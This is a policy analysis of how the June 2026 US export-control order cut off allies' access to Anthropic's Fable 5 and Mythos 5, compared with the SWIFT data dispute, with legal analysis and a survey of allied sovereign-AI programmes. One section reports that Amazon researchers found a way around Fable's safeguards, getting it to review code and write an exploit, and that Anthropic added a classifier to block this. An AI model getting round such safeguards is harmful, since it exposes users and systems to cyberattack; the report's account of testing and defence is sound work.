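Bargaining power explains the terms better than goodwill does. Parliament could refuse in 2010 because SWIFT had moved the data. Five years earlier, the Treasury could have ignored the vote. European governments would probably have accepted weaker safeguards, since they had signed the interim agreement and some of them regretted its rejection. A better deal required both moving the data and a legislature willing to use the leverage this created.

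The tracking programme's restriction to terrorism probably helped during the dispute over Iran. The Treasury runs the programme and also enforces American sanctions, and its sanctions office gives final approval to the data requests. Without the restriction, the Treasury could have used European payment records to find companies that traded with Iran, and the EU would have been supplying evidence for penalties against its own firms. AI safety work lacks this protection if the officials who receive a report about a flaw can use it to justify cutting off access.

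Russia's case was different because Russia was a target of sanctions and the other members excluded it, although its officials wanted to stay. FATF and the Egmont Group cited the war and lost trust as their reasons, so the case is poor evidence that financial coercion itself drives a target away from shared rules. It does suggest that a country may keep following the rules after losing its membership if breaking them would harm it, but that confidential exchange is harder to preserve once trust is gone.

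The evidence about allies comes from a single programme, and much of it from officials who run or benefit from that programme. The Treasury also read the Commission's 2022 report before publication to remove sensitive material. Security cooperation in general continued after the American order on AI models of 12 June 2026. Twelve days later, EU and American counter-terrorism officials met in Washington to discuss joint priorities, according to EEAS's *Counter-terrorism* (2026), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service.

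### How testing a model differs from tracing a payment

Investigators can search a payment record long after the payment, so an interruption in data collection leaves gaps but doesn't make earlier records useless. When Parliament rejected the interim agreement in 2010, the Treasury could still search data it had already collected. During three months of 2020, while its staff worked from home, the Treasury sent no new data requests but continued to run urgent searches.

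Testers need a working model, and for pre-release testing they need it before the public has it. An institute that gets access three weeks after release may still find a dangerous flaw, but attackers will have had three weeks to find it too, and the developer can no longer fix it before launch. A six-month gap like the one in 2010 could last as long as a model stays among the most capable. Old test results are also a poor guide to a new model, whereas investigators in 2010 may still have been able to use a 2008 payment to identify who was funding a terrorist.

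Europe's position is also weaker in AI than it was in the SWIFT case. Europe held data that the Treasury wanted, and SWIFT could move that data for €150 million. American companies hold the models that European institutes want to test, and Europe cannot relocate them. Allies can offer skilled testers, information about local threats and access to their markets, but Washington may find these easier to do without than the SWIFT data.

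The parallel works better for incident reports. Like a payment record, a report of how a model failed remains useful after the event, and the parties can limit who reads it and for what purpose. A clause in the 2010 agreement provides that it sets no precedent for sharing other kinds of data, but governments could still copy its rules on permitted uses and its system of overseers who can block searches.

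## The June 2026 cut-off of two American models

In June 2026, US allies lost access to two American AI models and regained access to one within three weeks. The episode is a direct example of allies losing AI models, for which financial coercion offers only analogies. The dates are well documented, but the motives are harder to establish because most accounts of them come from the two sides in the dispute or from unnamed people close to them.

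### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software and networks.

On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according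 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and he logged a reply at 9:57 p.m. Washington time and an error message at 9:59.

Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable in place. A third letter lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

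| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce letter and shutdown | None | None |
| 26 June | Trusted-partner letter | None | Approved American institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | Approved American institutions |
| 1 July | Fable returns | Users worldwide | Approved American institutions, with wider access under discussion |

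Reports disagreed about the terms on which Fable came back. Some said it returned in mid-June with checks on each user's nationality. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that carried this version, later withdrew it, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) settles the question, since it describes tighter safeguards, mentions no nationality checks, and offers Fable to users globally. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests still go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable came back slightly more restricted for users worldwide.

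Anthropic also promised to give the American government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The conditions in Lutnick's letter, as summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), overlap with these promises and extend to future models. *Fable is Back* (Alberto) quotes the letter's last reservation, under which Commerce may reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

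Access to Mythos returned more slowly abroad. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. A licence was no longer required, so the remaining limits depended on Anthropic's vetting and on informal talks with officials. A foreign bank or power company waiting for Mythos would have struggled to tell which of the two was causing the delay.

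### The letter and the law

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in such a letter the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Most export controls, by contrast, are published rules that bind every company. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

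These letters are quick to issue. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed this letter and that the law did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Commerce can therefore cut off access to a model with less consultation than it needs to restore access for a single foreign customer.

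The letter cited two legal grounds: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country. Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the legal basis. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice steps, and what criteria it would use to lift the order.

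The main legal dispute is whether remote use of a model is an export. A company can export technology without shipping anything, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a release has to reveal the technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

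Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the deemed-export rule in the same regulations expressly excludes the machine-readable version of a program that customers receive, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat one kind of laborious extraction as an export and ignore the other.

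Alternatively, Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain what someone needs to build a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It would not justify this letter very well, because the letter named the models and not any class of answers. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access, as a sign that current law does not provide it. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes write down powers that an agency already has.

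Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Whether the directive was lawful made little immediate difference to allied users, because the letter took effect at once and the controls lasted only eighteen days, a short time in which to win a lawsuit.

### Two earlier episodes

An earlier US attempt to control who could have advanced AI was much more lenient towards allies. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion rule, a framework for controlling the spread of AI models and large clusters of advanced chips (King & Spalding). The rule extended export controls to model weights for the first time and set quotas on the chips that most countries could buy, but exempted 18 allies from the new chip licence requirements, according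 to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the trusted partners and adds that the rule did not control open-source models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion rule, and stopped enforcing it. The Japanese or German government could read the rule and find its country on the favoured list. The June letter was private and had no such list. It also reached further than the rule, which covered weights but not the use of a model over the internet.

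The dispute over Microsoft's services to the International Criminal Court was closer to an ordinary sanction. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official listed, and by May he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Both can be true, since a company can disconnect one official and keep serving the rest of the court.

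Unlike the June order, the sanctions on the court had a named target and an obvious purpose, which was to stop the investigations. They also affected a service in an allied country that supports the court.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Both sides had an interest in how the June order looked, because officials had to defend an unprecedented use of export controls and Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier.

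According to the government, Anthropic was careless. An official told Axios that the company knew someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

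The White House said it had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign telecoms company with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any such threat. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique on Fable. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

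Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of tests, the company added that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

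Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that a group of security experts made a similar point in an open letter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

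Anthropic's account also has a weak spot. The company said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had heard about the plan several times and did not object. Not objecting is different from approving, and the officials have no formal power to approve a release.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. If a Chinese model could do what Amazon made Fable do, withdrawing Fable did not keep that ability from China. The government could still reasonably worry about the next bypass. Fable's filters keep its users from reaching the abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats the filters broadly. But that worry would justify keeping Fable off the market permanently, or at least until the filters were much stronger. The government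 let it return after 18 days with better protection against one technique and promises about future models. CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, according to an American official, so the review was not a formality.

### Whether this was coercion

Economic coercion means threatening or imposing an economic loss to change what another party does. By that definition, the government coerced Anthropic. It demanded a fix or a withdrawal, imposed a large loss when it got neither, and ended the loss once the company accepted its conditions.

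According to the official's account in Axios, Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter on 12 June and said it would effectively force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Commerce intended the worldwide shutdown, which was not merely a result of Anthropic's inability to sort its users. Commerce used its export control power over foreigners' access to recall a product from Americans too.

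On this evidence, allied governments appear to have been bystanders. The US government published no demand that they could have met, and access returned because of what Anthropic agreed to do. It may have made a demand privately, and the G7 leaders' meeting in France within days of the order, which Trump, Lutnick and Bessent attended, would have been a convenient occasion. According to Axios, the allies used the meeting to call for global cooperation on safety standards.

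The bystander reading fits the four days after 26 June less well. Until then, Americans and foreigners alike had lost the models. The trusted-partner letter then restored Mythos to American institutions only. Allies still received no demand, but Commerce had chosen to pass them over, since it could have listed a British bank or a Japanese grid operator. Access depended on the employer rather than the user's nationality, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos again, while an American engineer at an unlisted French company could not.

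Another reading focuses on what Washington can do, whatever its motives. A government that can withdraw a valuable service, restore it to chosen users and withdraw it again has leverage over everyone who wants the service, even if it has never asked them for anything. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* takes this view. It describes frontier models as new instruments of American influence and the June restrictions as part of a more transactional approach to alliances. It notes that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to the best models. The timing alone is weak evidence of a bargain, because Pax Silica was under way before the order.

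On 1 July, the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Project Glasswing. He also said that a planned dialogue with Washington would probably cover frontier models, and that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation". The last remark suggests that someone had considered trading changes in legislation for access. The Commission may have been thinking of older American complaints about its technology laws, but it evidently expected access and regulation to come up in the same conversations.

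The two readings can both be right. The June order coerced a company and was not aimed at allies, but it gave Washington a tested way to coerce them later. The motive should matter to an ally trying to predict American policy, because a government that acted over one security flaw may not act again until it finds another. It matters less to an ally choosing a supplier, which faces the same loss whether Washington is angry with it, angry with Anthropic or honestly worried about hackers.

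### Who receives new models first

The government still had influence over access after Fable returned. On 2 June, ten days before the cut-off, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show the government new models with strong cyber abilities before release. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models.

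Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request made before a model had come out. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But it said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders and global partners (Cybersecurity Dive).

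The general release came on 9 July, after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source who called this a green light and a White House official who rejected the description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

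A similar disagreement followed over Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the administration launched in mid-July. White House (2026) presents it as a way to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and get the flaws patched quickly, and mentions no role in deciding who receives a model. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the clearinghouse would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites a source who said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner when future models are released to selected partners. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

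The denials are probably correct as statements of law, but they are harder to accept as a description of how companies decide. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler's testimony in July is stronger evidence, because he gave it publicly and under his own name. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days have reason to take a government request seriously even without a formal licensing rule.

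For allies, this arrangement may matter more than another sudden shutdown would. A staged release that favours American companies can leave foreign users weeks behind on every new model, but it gets little press coverage because they lose no access they already had. They would also have nobody to appeal to, because the government denies making the decision and the company says it is honouring a request. Foreign testing institutes risk the same delay as foreign customers.

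### What an 18-day episode can measure

The June order has some features of a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Nothing allied users had done caused it. Fable disappeared within minutes, as Willison's log shows, and came back on a known date, so a researcher with usage data could compare use before, during and after the cut-off.

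Such data could show how many users moved to Opus 4.8, which the error message recommended, how many went to OpenAI or a Chinese developer, and how many returned to Fable in July. They could also show which organisations had a working fallback. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some companies' software automatically adopts the latest model, so some may not have known they depended on Fable until it stopped.

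The cut-off was a mild test, however. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations can have built much around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Losing a model that a health service had relied on for a year, or every American model at once, would do far more damage. Any damage researchers find from June 2026 is best treated as a lower bound for these more severe cut-offs.

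It is also hard to find a good comparison group for the allies. Suppose that between May and September the share of non-American models rises from 10 to 16 per cent of allied companies' AI use, and from 5 to 9 per cent of American companies' use. The allied increase of 6 points partly reflects the arrival of better Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 in July. Subtracting the American increase of 4 points removes that influence and leaves 2 points. But American companies also lost Fable, and some may have diversified for the same reason as the allies. If so, the subtraction also removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. The period after 26 June, when only American institutions had Mythos, offers a cleaner comparison, but it covers only a few days and a few organisations.

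Government policy is even harder to study this way. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* points out that in early June, before the order, the EU had launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the cut-off. A ministry that approved money in the autumn for a domestic model could have been reacting to any of these events, or carrying out a plan from the year before.

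People also did not return to their earlier beliefs about how dependable access was once it was restored. On the Sunday after the shutdown, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the loss of Mythos and Fable as an example of what can happen to countries that rely too much on certain models. Users could go back to Fable on 1 July, but they now knew that access could be cut off in an evening and that it had returned in under three weeks. Governments will differ on which of these facts they weigh more heavily.

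## Evidence on whether allies are turning to domestic models

The documented response to the June 2026 cut-off consists mostly of speeches and national strategies, and much of the spending on domestic AI was planned before the cut-off. Speeches are weak evidence that an ally is turning to domestic models because they don't commit its government to anything. A strategy is slightly better evidence because it commits officials to a plan, and a budget is better still, though a later government can leave the money unspent. A signed contract is stronger because it binds the buyer. Measured use is the strongest evidence, since a country can pay for a domestic model that hardly anyone adopts. An ally that decided to rely less on American models would probably show it first in speeches, and only much later in the models its ministries and companies use.

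### What allies said, and what they had already planned

Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the order, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Mark Carney had drawn much the same lesson for Canada within two days of the order. In Britain, Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that the government could not rely on allies and should sort out funding for start-ups. The order evidently gave all of them a new argument against dependence on American technology, but it is harder to say whether it changed their minds, because European leaders had been complaining about that dependence for years.

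Governments had also been spending on domestic AI for some time. In April 2026, two months before the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an index of such projects in countries other than the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's co-authors, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 to build large language models. A later count would suggest that the cut-off made a difference only if the number of projects had grown faster than before.

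The programmes below all began before the order. India is an American partner and not a treaty ally, but it faces the same choice.

| Government | Programme | Start or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Very large AI data centres ("gigafactories") | First round of interest in 2025 |
| France | Framework agreement between the armed forces ministry and Mistral, a French AI developer | January 2026 |
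| UK | £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 | 2025 |
| UK | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit to invest in domestic firms | April 2026 |
| Canada | Up to C$2 billion for domestic computing power | 2024 |
| Japan | Domestic models and computing power as a fallback | Listed in the April 2026 index |
| South Korea | Contest among five teams to build national models | August 2025 |
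| India | Government support for Sarvam's Indian-language models | 2025 |

The French agreement is a signed contract, so it is stronger evidence than any speech, but it came five months before the order. Britain's shift also seems to have begun before the order. Its public AI computing capacity had already grown about tenfold in the year after January 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The government published a £1.1 billion hardware plan in the same month as the cut-off, but officials must have started work on a plan of that size well before then. A group of British firms was already building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

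Woodward and Rogoyski write that the reaction to the order, including a rush to hedge and find other suppliers, matched what Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints predicts. The speeches fit this account, but the national programmes Woodward and Rogoyski discuss fit it less well because most began before the order.

The clearest new policy outside the EU's own programmes is a planned partnership between the EU and Canada. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, sees it as an attempt to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. But the partnership is meant to be broad, and both sides have many other reasons to want it, including trade and defence.

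If Japan, South Korea or India now increases its budget for domestic models, the cut-off can explain at most the amount above what the country had already planned under its earlier programmes. Even that amount could have other causes, such as cheaper chips or a new government.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

On 30 July 2026, seven weeks after the order, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) describes the aim as training frontier models without depending on the United States.

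The EU's plan for AI gigafactories predates the cut-off, though the timing of the tender makes it look like a response. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* says the EU held a first round of interest in 2025 and later raised the number of sites to seven because that round had gone well. Earlier versions of the plan had four or five. The cut-off cannot explain why the programme exists, but it may have helped the larger version win support. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that European leaders feared that others could "weaponize" their dependence on foreign technology. McNeil's examples of their concerns are Donald Trump's attacks on EU technology rules and China's limits on mineral supplies.

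Most of the planned €30 billion is also uncertain. About €20 billion would have to come from private investors. The EU and its member states would provide the other €10 billion, but they had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened. In mid-November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, still described the seven sites as plans, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The target is to have them running by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026).

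The seven sites together would have at least 700,000 chips and more than double the EU's present AI computing power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000 chips, and the company intends to reach a million. If the EU finishes on time, its whole programme may still have fewer chips than Colossus 2.

The chips will also be American. A gigafactory would therefore protect Europe against an order like the one in June, but not against a decision to stop selling replacement chips, although that would take longer to do harm.

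Besides computing power, Europe needs a developer that can train a model people want to use. Mistral is the obvious candidate and runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, but McNeil judges that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese rivals like DeepSeek.

### What buyers use

The evidence on actual use points mainly to continued dependence on American providers. According to McNeil, the European Commission presented a report to the European Parliament in June in which it expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers, and found that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. The report came out at about the time of the cut-off, so it is best used as a baseline for later comparisons.

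Chinese models have been gaining users abroad since early 2025. The Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes this growth to low prices and improving abilities. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* finds that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models dominate open-weight model use worldwide. Chinese models' share would therefore probably have risen after June even without the order.

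The one relevant survey of buyers covers start-ups, not allied governments. Founders backed by the investor Y Combinator were asked what their companies use, and nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live products on open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter of 22 July in which the Little Tech Association, a lobby group, gave this figure to American officials. The group was arguing against limits on open-weight models, so it had a reason to choose a striking number. The survey shows that many young companies can manage without a closed model for most of their work. But most of them used American hosting companies or their own hardware, and a single survey can't show a change over time.

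None of these figures isolates the effect of the cut-off. Measuring that effect would require records of the same allied users' requests or spending before and after 12 June. Even those records might show little switching, because the model was so new when users lost access.

### Why most allies cannot match the leading developers

Cost is the main reason to doubt that strong statements will lead to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, point out that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, which also hold most of the relevant computing power. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by 3.5 each year since 2020, or by 2.4 each year since 2016. At the faster rate, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

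The computers cost more than a training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The €30 billion planned for seven gigafactories is about $4.9 billion each, near the top of that range, so the construction budget is realistic. But if training costs kept rising at the rates above while Europe built the sites, a leading run would cost 6 to 12 times as much in mid-2028 as in mid-2026. That growth may be slowing as developers run short of power, capital and data.

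Better algorithms also help countries that are willing to stay behind the leaders. They halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that takes 100 units of computing power to train today would take 12.5 in two years, even without better chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's.

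The usefulness of last year's model depends on the task. It can sort security logs, review code and prioritize software patches, but it may miss subtle flaws that an attacker with a newer model can find, so Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity". The case against training a frontier model is strongest for small states. It is weaker for the EU, which could afford a few multi-billion-dollar clusters if its members agreed to pay for them, although money alone would not provide the leading laboratories' know-how.

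Several more modest kinds of control are within reach of smaller states. The costs are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Form of control | What it involves | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
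| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and skills | Independent testing, and people who can adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The €10 billion of public money intended for gigafactories would pay for 57 domestic systems of the first kind at $200 million each, or about two for every EU country. The two options are not equivalent, because those systems would handle only sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. But if the concern is a sudden cut-off, the domestic systems are the cheaper option, would address the most urgent part of the problem, and could be ready sooner.

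Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy, so that if one layer fails, the others remain. A state would negotiate guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, run other models on domestic computers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. It would also share capacity with its neighbours, train people and maintain basic cyber security, which still stops most attacks.

The US government gave its own agencies similar advice in a national security memorandum of June 2026, which tells them to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems they depend on. If the US government takes these precautions with mostly American suppliers, an ally that does the same may just be careful, so its spending is not good evidence that it has stopped trusting the United States.

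### Several suppliers, local hosting and shared capacity

The easiest response is to buy from more than one company. An organisation with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept working through the June cut-off, which affected one developer. This protection is limited because one government has power over both companies. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25 per cent. If half of the orders against one supplier also covered the other, it would be 2.5 per cent.

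Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using two suppliers from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice the second country would be China, and many allied ministries and defence companies could not send their data to a Chinese provider. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, writing about African states, describes the choice between suppliers as one between two foreign dependencies. Depending on two countries is still better than depending on one if their governments are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time.

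Local hosting also offers limited protection if the model remains American, because an American order could still apply to it, as Abdillahi points out. Requiring a developer to run its model on servers inside the country may speed up responses and keep data closer to home, but it could also discourage companies from entering a small market. To be protected, a user needs the weights, the computers to run them and the legal right to keep using them.

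Most national projects are not yet independent. About 70 per cent of those in the CNAS index had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. The index concludes that building national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly shifts the dependence to another part of the same supply chain.

States that can't afford better computers alone could buy them by sharing the cost, as the EU already does with its supercomputers. India's new supercomputer uses American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates, which shows that countries can pool money across regions and that doing so may not end their dependence on Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice by working together.

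Shared projects are slow, however. Abdillahi expects joint African capacity to take five to ten years, while governments are negotiating access now. She therefore considers collective bargaining the most urgent option, though it may not be the most powerful in the long run. She cites American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, when the EU, acting as a bloc, secured looser rules for its members first and African states benefited only later. Collective bargaining does not require states to build anything, so the EU, Canada and others could start at once. They would still have to agree on what to ask for, and a state that already had good access might prefer to keep its own arrangement.

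### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models give an ally the most protection for its money if they are good enough. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Barry reaches a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

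The December result is especially relevant to the cut-off because Mythos 5 was one of the two models Washington withdrew. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. An ally that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could therefore download a rough equivalent, at least for these tasks, about five months later. Anthropic had better models by then, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

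A model that lags by only a few months can also do much worse on the hardest tasks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the July assessment by AISI and CAISI, the earlier Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program under attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about twenty. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models.

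National projects relied on open-weight models before anyone had lost access. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that, of the 40 language model projects that had disclosed their method to the CNAS index, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, 17 trained one from scratch and 4 did both. Many "domestic" models are therefore foreign models with added local training. They protect well against a cut-off because the state has its own copy, but their next version may depend on a foreign company's next release.

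The company behind an open-weight model is increasingly likely to be Chinese. CFG warns that relying on Chinese open-weight models without much thought would replace one dependency with another. The new dependency would be milder, since Beijing could restrict only future releases.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts use through APIs, websites and apps. It also exempts technology that is already public, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

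Beijing's draft is almost the reverse of Washington's June order, which stopped foreigners from using models over the internet. The draft would not restrict that use but would control transfers of the technology itself. This suits Chinese companies that sell access, but it suits a cautious ally less well, because a government can later withdraw hosted access.

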